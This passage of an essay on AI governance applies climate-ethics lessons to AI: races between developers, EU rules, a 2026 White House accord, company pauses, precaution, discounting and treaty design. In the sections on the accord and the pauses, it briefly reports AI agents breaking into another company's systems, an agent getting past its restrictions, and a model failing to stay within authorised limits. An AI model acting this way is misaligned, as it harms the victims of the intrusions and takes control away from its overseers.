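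Gardiner declines to tie the storm to capitalism. He also complains that many people use the word to mean whatever system exists now, so that blaming it explains nothing. Fritsch makes a more specific claim, citing the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. Wright conceded that any economic system can pass harm to the future, but thought capitalism especially likely to do so because private investors make decisions that a democracy could debate openly.

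Both accounts can be true. Fritsch explains why a manager who cares about the future may still act as if she did not, which makes it hard to tell whether a company, including an AI developer, is acting out of rivalry or short-sightedness. However, public ownership would not by itself end competition over AI, because the United States and China would still have reasons to race if each nationalised its AI companies.

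### Ten competitors

Rivalry can do as much damage as in the pollution example, even when none of the harm falls on later generations. Suppose ten actors alive at the same time can each do something that benefits that actor by 1 and harms the group by 3, shared equally among all ten. Each actor bears only 0.3 of the harm from its own act, so acting leaves it 0.7 better off whatever the others do.

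| How many act | Result for each one that acts | Result for each one that refrains |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Six | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| All ten | −2 | – |

If all ten act, each ends at −2, the same as a later generation in the pollution example. But here the people who act are the ones who lose, and a binding agreement not to act would bring all ten back to 0. Even an agreement among only four would help its members slightly, since they would end at −1.8 instead of −2.

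Several leading AI developers and their governments say they would prefer to slow down if others did too, which fits the example well. But AI competition differs from the example in ways that change the result.

One difference from climate change is that AI has few leading competitors. Suppose each actor gains 1 by acting and causes harm of 3, shared equally among *n* actors. Each then loses 3/*n* from its own act, so it gains more than it loses only if there are more than three actors. With two, each would gain 1 and lose 1.5, so both would stop without a treaty. This might describe two governments whose citizens bore all the harm, but not two companies, because most of the people a company could harm are neither its owners nor its staff.

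If advanced AI caused human extinction, the people who run AI companies would die too. But a selfish executive deciding whether to join the race would consider only how much danger the company adds. If the race already carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction and joining it raises the risk to 21 per cent, the executive weighs only the added percentage point against the chance of winning.

The winner may also take most of the reward. Suppose the ten actors compete for a single prize worth 10, with equal chances. If all of them race, each can expect a gain of 1 and harm of 3, for a net result of −2, as before. But if only one races, it wins the whole prize and ends at +9.7, compared with +0.7 before. This makes an agreement to refrain much harder to keep, because the first to break it has far more to gain.

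Finally, the competitors disagree about the danger. If one of them believes that each act costs the group only 0.5 in total, it expects everyone to end at +0.5 if all ten act, so it sees a ban as a loss. Inspections and penalties can reassure a competitor that fears cheating, but persuading one that sees no need for the rule would take better evidence about the risk. Countries have had similar arguments about climate costs, but they have had much firmer science to appeal to.

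### AI policy so far

Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, contrasts forty years of climate institutions with AI's few underfunded safety institutes and voluntary commitments. Chatonsky, who invests in and advises AI companies, calls this neglect a moral choice. He is right that AI has no binding global treaty, but he goes too far in saying that no safety testing is mandatory. Since 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. The number of climate institutions is also a poor measure of success, since emissions have kept rising.

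#### The EU's postponed rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it became law in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026. The same requirements were due to apply a year later to AI built into products such as medical devices. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

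A delay of this kind has different consequences for AI than for climate change. If the tasks AI can complete double in length every 4 to 4.5 months, as Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated, they will be roughly 12 to 16 times as long after sixteen months. Rules may then be out of date before they take effect, because they were written for very different systems. By contrast, sixteen months of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate would add about 0.03°C to peak warming on UNEP's figures, a small amount of damage that would last for centuries.

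Slowness partly explains the EU's decision to postpone the duties, since the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. But the EU passed the amendment about eight months after the Commission proposed it, whereas the original law took more than three years. The same amendment bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. European lawmakers can evidently act fast when industry wants relief or the victims are easy to identify. The Commission also wanted to help European companies compete, which suggests that rivalry played a part. Most of the people the postponed duties would protect are alive now, so the delay is weak evidence that the EU is passing burdens to later generations.

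#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

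The accord is evidence against the charge that institutions are slow, because it was reached about eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. But it could come so quickly partly because it binds nobody. Like the voluntary pledges of Rio and Paris, it is easy for a later president or chief executive to drop.

Rivalry among the six companies does not explain why the accord is voluntary. Countries have no world government to bind them, but these companies all operate under American law, and Congress could set the same rules for all of them. At least one, OpenAI, had asked for binding national regulation, as Reuters reported earlier that month in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Competition with China might explain the voluntary approach, and so might doubt about the danger. Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going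 to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The accord may therefore be short-sighted, but it is not clear evidence of indifference to future generations, because a government that underestimates AI risk also leaves its own citizens exposed.

#### Calls to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's leader Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting such evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this commitment and that xAI's Elon Musk agreed with Amodei.

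Rivals in the ten-actor example would be expected to behave this way. Anthropic took the step it could manage alone and asked for agreement on the one that would make it lose ground to competitors. The executives' support is weaker evidence of far-sightedness than it seems, because every actor in the example would also prefer that everyone show restraint. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, suggested the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

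Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that on 25 September the American government announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. This is some evidence that rivals can cooperate on AI, but both countries gain from hearing about an accident early, and neither has to give up its position in the race to do so. A limit on development would be much harder to agree on, because each side would have to trust or verify the other's restraint.

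#### Pauses by single companies

The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence that rivalry alone does not explain how AI companies behave. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got past its restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models. According to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

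In the ten-actor example, a company that holds back alone gives up 0.7 for nothing in return. These companies held back anyway. Some of their staff and leaders probably wanted to prevent harm regardless of the loss to the company, but the companies also bore more of the harm than the example assumes. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers has to answer to victims, customers and investigators, and may lose control of its own systems. If its share of the damage is large enough, stopping is in its own interest.

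Most of the pauses followed incidents, and the shelved model had misbehaved in tests. These cases show that developers can respond within days or weeks to a fault they can see, which climate institutions have rarely done. They are much weaker evidence that developers would respond to slow harms such as gradual disempowerment, where no single event would force a company to stop and much of the damage might fall on people who were never its customers.

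## Which lessons of climate ethics carry over to AI

Philosophers have spent more than thirty years studying how people should respond to climate change, and people who worry about AI often borrow their conclusions. Each conclusion depends on some fact about the climate. For example, a limit on total emissions makes sense because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. Applying a conclusion to AI can be a mistake if AI has no corresponding feature.

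### Uncertainty does not excuse inaction

At the Rio summit in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This precautionary principle is fairly weak, since it rules out an excuse without requiring any particular action. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists proposed a stronger one at the Wingspread conference in 1998, which put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. Chatonsky likewise thinks that people who say everything is fine with AI should have to show it.

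Gardiner developed a principle for catastrophic risks in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from maximin, a rule for choosing when nobody knows the probabilities. The rule is to take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *‘We simply do not know’*, a paper on regulation under uncertainty, quotes his example. Someone following maximin would choose an option that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist over one that brings either $100 or a bullet.

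In many ordinary cases, maximin is much too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth 7 or 6 with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the better outcome is 99 per cent likely, in which case the options are worth 6.99 and 14.9 on average. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

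- Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rules out could have unacceptable results.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner argues that climate change meets these conditions because the climate system is too complex for anyone to estimate probabilities reliably, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy can afford to stabilise emissions.

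The more extreme AI risks also involve unreliable probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. Whether they are realistic is more controversial, but the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make it harder to dismiss a loss of control as fantasy. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. *‘We simply do not know’* objects that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. It makes a similar objection to very rapid emissions cuts, which could raise energy prices and increase poverty. It adds that Gardiner applied his principle to genetically modified crops too, an example that now looks out of date.

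The objection is stronger for AI because some people might gain decades of life from it. But precaution often only postpones AI's benefits. Most people could accept going without them for six months of testing if the alternative were a serious risk of extinction. The principle therefore supports short delays much better than a permanent ban.

Another rule, minimax regret, gives more weight to lost benefits. It selects the option with the smallest greatest possible regret, where regret is how much better people would have done with the other option. In the earlier example, the living get 80 more years if they build AI and it works, none if it fails, and 40 if they wait. They lose 40 years by waiting if AI would have worked, and 40 by building if it fails, so the two options tie. If they also count the ten later generations, the greatest regret from waiting is still 40 years per head, but the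 greatest regret from building rises to 1,640.

In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) object that real choices are rarely between a catastrophe and a cheap, well-defined alternative. Nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free world energy system would look like, and a government that pursues one too fast may lose power to opponents who do nothing about climate change. "Pausing AI" is just as vague until someone says who would pause, what they would stop doing and for how long. Precaution also has to cover the dangers of the remedy, since a pause by one careful developer could let a careless rival take the lead.

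Regulators can sometimes act without precise probabilities by using break-even analysis. *‘We simply do not know’* gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting wherever the true benefit lies in that range. For AI, suppose that mandatory testing costs $1 billion a year and that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. Testing is then worthwhile if it lowers the yearly risk by at least 0.01 percentage points. Regulators still have to judge whether testing would lower the risk that much, but this is easier than estimating the whole risk.

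*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's attempt to find one central principle and instead describes several precautionary practices used in navigation. A captain in fog might slow down and post a lookout without calculating the chance of a collision. AI developers can similarly release a system to a few users first and keep the ability to withdraw it. These practices and the weaker Rio principle carry over to AI more easily than maximin, which applies only if people care little about AI's benefits.

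### Weak agreements can displace strong ones

Gardiner complains that the Paris Agreement has absorbed massive amounts of time and energy. He compares the limited progress under it to cheese on a string that people who care about the climate keep chasing. In the 2017 essay, he describes how people who do not want a problem solved can obstruct a solution. They can make an agreement voluntary and hard to enforce, or strengthen other institutions that hinder a solution, such as trade rules that forbid sanctions against polluters. They can also offer a shadow solution that uses up the political will for a better one.

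A weak agreement does this damage only if it takes the place of a stronger one. Gardiner accepts that governments could work on new institutions while continuing the UN climate talks, and that each effort might help the other. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but it gave governments a framework for negotiating such limits, which they agreed on in the Montreal Protocol two years later.

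The danger that a weak agreement will take the place of a stronger one is at least as great for AI as for climate change. A politician who opposes a safety law can point to the voluntary White House accord and say that companies have already dealt with the problem. If AI advances quickly, there may be little time to replace a weak agreement after it fails. But rejecting every voluntary measure would mean losing improvements such as letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Supporters of a voluntary agreement can reduce the danger by setting a date for turning it into law and saying what they will do if companies break it.

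### Discounting future harm

Economists usually give less weight to costs and benefits the later they arrive. The rate at which the weight falls comes from a formula by the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

where r is the yearly discount rate, δ is the rate at which people discount well-being merely because it comes later, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η, like γ in Jones's model, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A high g raises the discount rate because a dollar matters less to someone richer.

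In his 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent for δ, 1 for η and 1.3 per cent for g, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. He included the 0.1 per cent only because humanity might not survive. Other economists, including William Nordhaus, preferred rates closer to the returns people earn on investments. With δ at 1.5 per cent, η at 2 and g at 1.5 per cent, the rate is 4.5 per cent. The table shows how much a harm of $1 trillion counts for today.

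| Discount rate | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $870 billion | $62 billion |
| 4.5% | $644 billion | $150 million |

The lower rate makes the near harm count for about a third more and the distant harm count for more than 400 times as much, so the choice of rate can decide whether large emissions cuts seem worth their cost. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe in 2036 can ignore most of this dispute, because the harm is very large at either rate.

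The dispute over discount rates also applies to AI when its effects last. Suppose an entrenched bad government does $10 billion of damage every year, starting in ten years and never stopping. The present value of that damage is about $630 billion at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, but only $150 billion at 4.5 per cent. Damage more than a century away makes up 28 per cent of the total at the lower rate and less than 2 per cent at the higher one.

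AI could also change the discount rate. If it raised growth to 10 per cent a year, Stern's other values would give a rate of 10.1 per cent, and $1 trillion of harm in 200 years would count for about $4,400. The reasoning is that the victims would be so rich that they would hardly notice the loss. But the owners of AI might get rich while other people's consumption fell by 1 per cent a year. For those people, the same values give a rate of −0.9 per cent, so a later loss would count for more than an equal loss today.

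The Ramsey formula is also a poor guide to extinction risk. Economists designed it to compare small changes in consumption, and it assumes that someone will be there to consume. A risk of extinction raises δ, so the future counts for less because it may never happen. That discount makes sense when deciding whether to build a bridge, since people may not be around to use it, but it doesn't justify neglecting work that would lower the risk of extinction.

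### Shared scientific assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, has scientists assess published research and does none of its own. Government representatives approve the main summaries line by line, so governments cannot easily dismiss the findings in them.

Chatonsky calls the IPCC humanity's most successful institutional response to a complex global risk. In June 2026 he proposed an equivalent for AI that would be independent of companies and any single government and would publish an assessment perhaps every six months. He wanted it to build shared facilities for testing AI and to protect researchers who report misalignment. He did not mention that the UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report that does not prescribe policy.

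The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does similar work outside the UN. About 30 countries nominated experts to advise on it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between.

Scientific panels could help to settle the competitors' disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but they would have much weaker evidence than the IPCC had. As Chatonsky says, climate scientists have thermometers, satellites and ice cores, whereas nobody has a reliable method for checking whether a highly capable AI system is aligned. Anyone can measure the air, but outsiders often need a company's permission to study its unreleased models, so a panel that relied on published research could miss the most important evidence.

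The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce a full assessment. At AI's recent pace, a report on AI that took this long would be out of date before it appeared. AI panels therefore need short, frequent reports and access to company data more than they need line-by-line approval by governments. Emissions have risen a great deal since the IPCC's first report in 1990, so even an excellent panel may not change policy.

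### Institutions for future generations

To remedy short-sighted institutions, Gardiner proposes a global constitutional convention modelled on the one that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787. Representatives would meet for a limited time to propose rules and institutions that protect later generations, and begin setting them up. He does not specify what these institutions would look like, partly because nobody yet knows which would work and partly to avoid dividing supporters at the start.

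Bourban, in *Climate Policy After Paris*, doubts that new global institutions could be created soon enough, given how little carbon dioxide the world can still emit. He would concentrate on national and local action. Gardiner replies that decades of national and local efforts have not achieved nearly enough. He adds that the American convention took only a few months and that its plan took effect within a few years.

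The American example suggests that a convention can work quickly, but its delegates came from states that already shared a congress and had recently fought a war together. Nearly 200 countries would have much more to disagree about. Even if a convention met in 2027 and moved as fast as the American one, its institutions would begin work around 2029. Some forecasters expect very capable AI only a few years after that, and governments have not yet agreed to hold a convention.

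A few countries have created smaller bodies for the same purpose. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews whether they consider the long-term effects of their decisions, but cannot veto those decisions. Israel's parliament had a commissioner who could comment on bills, but it appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006. Hungary created a separate commissioner in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy ombudsman a few years later. Politicians who find such a body inconvenient can weaken it without opposition from the future people it is meant to protect.

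In September 2024, governments adopted a UN Declaration on Future Generations, promising to take the interests of future people into account. The declaration is not legally binding, and governments do not plan to review it until the UN session that begins in 2028, by which time they may already have made important decisions about AI.

These institutions would do little to prevent a sudden AI catastrophe within the next few years, and an ordinary safety regulator acting for people now alive could do more. The institutions could be much more useful against gradual disempowerment and lasting entrenchment. For example, before a government gave an AI system control of its welfare payments, a commissioner could ask whether officials would still be able to run the service without it in twenty years. The main aim should be to let later generations change course, since a constitution that fixed today's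 values too firmly could itself be a form of lock-in.

### A carbon budget and a limit on computing power

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide people can emit while still having a given chance of staying below a temperature limit. It works because warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, by about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes. A tonne has nearly the same effect whoever emits it, whether this year or in ten years. If one generation uses most of the budget, less remains for the next.

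The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on training compute, the number of calculations developers use to train a system. Compute is an attractive target because large training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can detect, and because more compute tends to produce more capable systems. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

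But the danger from AI does not add up as warming does. Ten factories that each emit a tonne of carbon dioxide cause the same warming as one that emits ten, whereas ten small AI systems may be far less dangerous than a single system trained with the same total compute. A limit on the compute used in each training run therefore makes more sense than a global budget for compute.

Even a limit on each training run becomes outdated as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of 64 in four years, and a system that once needed 10²⁶ calculations would need about 1.6 × 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold. Compute limits can give regulators time and help them choose which systems to examine first,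 but regulators also have to test what the systems can do.

### Responsibility for past emissions

McLaughlin observes that debates about historical responsibility are arguably the most prominent in climate justice. The United States has produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and much of it is still warming the planet. Many philosophers conclude that countries with large past emissions should make deeper cuts and help poorer countries pay for climate damage. This argument is stronger than resentment about the past because past emissions cause harm today and present citizens still benefit from the wealth those emissions helped create.

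Writers on existential risk often avoid blaming anyone. McLaughlin quotes Ord's warning that it would be "a disaster" to turn the protection of humanity's future into a partisan issue. Avoiding blame may help build a broad coalition, but it can also let the people who create a danger escape responsibility for it.

The case for applying historical responsibility to AI is that a few companies in a few countries have built the most powerful systems and earned most of the money from them. People in poor countries did little to create the danger but could die from it. AI developers also have a weaker excuse than early coal users, who did not know about global warming. Chatonsky points out that OpenAI's Sam Altman signed a public statement on extinction risk while leading one of the companies advancing the technology fastest.

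Past contributions are a poor way to divide responsibility for AI. A country that has produced a quarter of emissions has caused roughly a quarter of the resulting warming. But if ten companies build similar systems and one releases the system that causes a disaster, their shares of past compute do very little to show who is to blame. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Responsibility should depend mainly on who is taking risks now and who can stop them. Liability for smaller accidents can still help, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it.

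### Adaptation after the event

People can adapt to some climate change and improve sea walls and cooling centres as they learn from each flood or heatwave. Adaptation has limits, but it saves lives even where efforts to cut emissions have failed.

Societies could also recover from many AI harms. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects around a tenth of the world's population but still allows eventual recovery. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed about a third of its people. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, engineers could repair the software and improve their backups. Governments could support workers who lost their jobs and change the support if it proved inadequate.

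Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, and gradual disempowerment could weaken people's ability to correct problems. A government that planned to fix AI problems as they appeared would be gambling that the first serious one would leave it able to respond.

Some adaptation can come early enough to count as prevention. Hospitals can keep paper procedures in case their computers fail, and operators can make sure people are able to run a power grid without AI. These measures would make it harder for one failure to spread, though they would not stop every dangerous system.

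### Broome's proposal to compensate the present

In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome proposed that people now alive cut emissions and compensate themselves by leaving less of other kinds of wealth to the future. They would make no sacrifice, and later generations would inherit fewer buildings and machines but a much better climate. Broome thought it would be better still for the living to make the sacrifice, but he doubted that they would.

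Suppose cutting emissions costs the living 1 unit and spares their successors 3 units of harm. The living could recover that unit by investing 1 unit less. If that investment would have been worth 2 units to their successors, the successors still gain 1 unit overall. The proposal works because each generation leaves a large inheritance that it can reduce, and because money can make up for most of what people lose by using less fossil fuel.

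Gardiner worries that paying the living not to harm later generations encourages extortion. If the living learn that they can demand such payment, they may demand as much as they can get. A critic could answer that a slightly unfair deal is better for later generations than unlimited warming.

Governments could use Broome's method to pay for AI safety by borrowing money for research and inspections. Later taxpayers, who would benefit from the lower risk, would repay the debt. If AI made those taxpayers much richer, they would hardly notice the cost. Lenders might worry that a catastrophe would prevent repayment, but they would have the same worry about any other long-term loan.

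The method works badly for a long delay, because some people would die before a cure arrived, and money would be of little use to them. In the earlier example, at a 10 per cent risk of failure, each living person would lose an average of 32 years of life if we waited a generation. If each year of life is valued at $250,000, the American figure that Jones uses, compensation would come to $8 million per person. For 8.3 billion people, that is more than 500 times what the world produces in a year. Even at a tenth of that value, compensation would take about 55 years of world output.

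A short delay that removed the danger would require much less compensation, since mainly the old and sick would lose from it. Broome's proposal also doesn't remove the competitive pressure on AI developers, since one that paused could still lose its market even if people alive today were fully compensated as a group.

### The hope that visible damage will bring action

A problem does not always become easier to solve once everyone can see it. Visible smog and polluted rivers helped bring about stricter environmental laws. But Hourdequin notes that carbon dioxide emissions continued to rise after the Paris Agreement, even though the following decade was the hottest on record. Fires and floods can increase public concern, but voters may still not know which policy to support or may be unwilling to pay for it.

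People act on visible harm most readily when they can identify its cause and remove it quickly. Some AI accidents meet this condition, as the pauses of 2026 showed, but a minor accident may reveal little about a more capable system. Waiting for a disaster large enough to convince everyone would be worse for AI than for climate policy, because humanity might not recover from the first AI disaster on that scale. Governments can avoid relying on luck by deciding in advance which test results or incidents will trigger a pause.

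### The Montreal Protocol as a rival precedent

The Montreal Protocol is a more hopeful precedent than the climate treaties. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-damaging chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over the coming decades. Cheap substitutes and pressure for common rules helped, as Shahar and Schmidtz point out, but the treaty also had several features that the Paris Agreement lacks.

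The 1987 treaty required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of chemicals it covered, by the end of the century. Expert panels then reviewed the science and the available substitutes, and governments tightened the limits, agreeing in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely. Governments could speed up cuts in chemicals already covered without every country having to ratify a new treaty.

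Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which made free riding costly. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund that helped them change their factories. Every UN member had joined by 2009.

The treaty also served the interests of people alive at the time. American government analysts estimated that it would benefit the United States by about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the country had acted alone, its benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. Most countries have much less reason to act alone on climate change, because it is a commons problem.

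British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs while researchers were still confirming the hole's cause. The precautionary principle was easy to apply here because CFCs were useful but replaceable, so countries gave up little by phasing them out.

AI resembles this case in some important ways. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, and they depend on even fewer chip manufacturers. Governments could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that rejected common safety rules, and could offer access to safe AI to those that accepted them. If a catastrophe would kill people now alive, rich and powerful countries also have a selfish reason to prevent it. A treaty could begin with modest testing requirements and let experts tighten them each year.

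The biggest difference between advanced AI and CFCs is that advanced AI has no good substitute. A refrigerator works almost as well without CFCs, but a government might believe that relying on a safer, weaker AI system would make it lose a war. AI companies would also be giving up their main product, whereas CFCs were a small part of the business for large chemical companies such as DuPont. Research that made safe systems as useful as dangerous ones would help an AI treaty succeed, as new refrigerants helped the Montreal Protocol.

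Cheating may also be easier to hide with AI. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could do this because monitoring stations had measured the gas in the air. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so inspectors would have to track chips, electricity use and large data centres, which would get harder as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

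### The lessons side by side

| Lesson | What makes it sound for the climate or ozone layer | Whether AI is similar | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty does not excuse inaction | Severe, realistic harm and affordable precautions | Yes for testing and short delays; less so for a ban | Well |
| Weak agreements can displace strong ones | Limited time and political will | Yes, with perhaps even less time | Well |
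| The discount rate matters greatly | Much of the harm is centuries away | Only for lasting effects | In part |
| Scientists should assess the risk together | Public measurements and well-understood physics | Companies hold much of the evidence, and it changes fast | In part |
| Future generations need their own institutions | Existing institutions neglect distant harm | Yes for entrenchment, but new bodies may come too late for a near catastrophe | In part |
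| Set a total budget | Warming rises with total emissions | No, because danger depends on what each system can do | Poorly, though limits on each training run can help |
| Divide responsibility by past contributions | Past emissions cause present harm | Mostly no, because present decisions matter more | Poorly, except for accidents that people survive |
| Adapt after the event | Harm is often gradual and survivable | Yes for many harms, but not for an existential catastrophe | Dangerous if it replaces prevention |
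| Compensate the present from the future's inheritance | Money can replace most of what the living give up | Yes for safety spending, but not for lives lost in a long delay | Poorly for long delays |
| Visible damage will bring action | Weak even for climate change | Small accidents have brought pauses, but a large one could be final | Dangerous to rely on |
| Copy the Montreal Protocol | Few producers, cheap substitutes and detectable cheating | Few producers, but no cheap substitute and harder detection | Well for the design of a treaty, less well for the chance of getting one |
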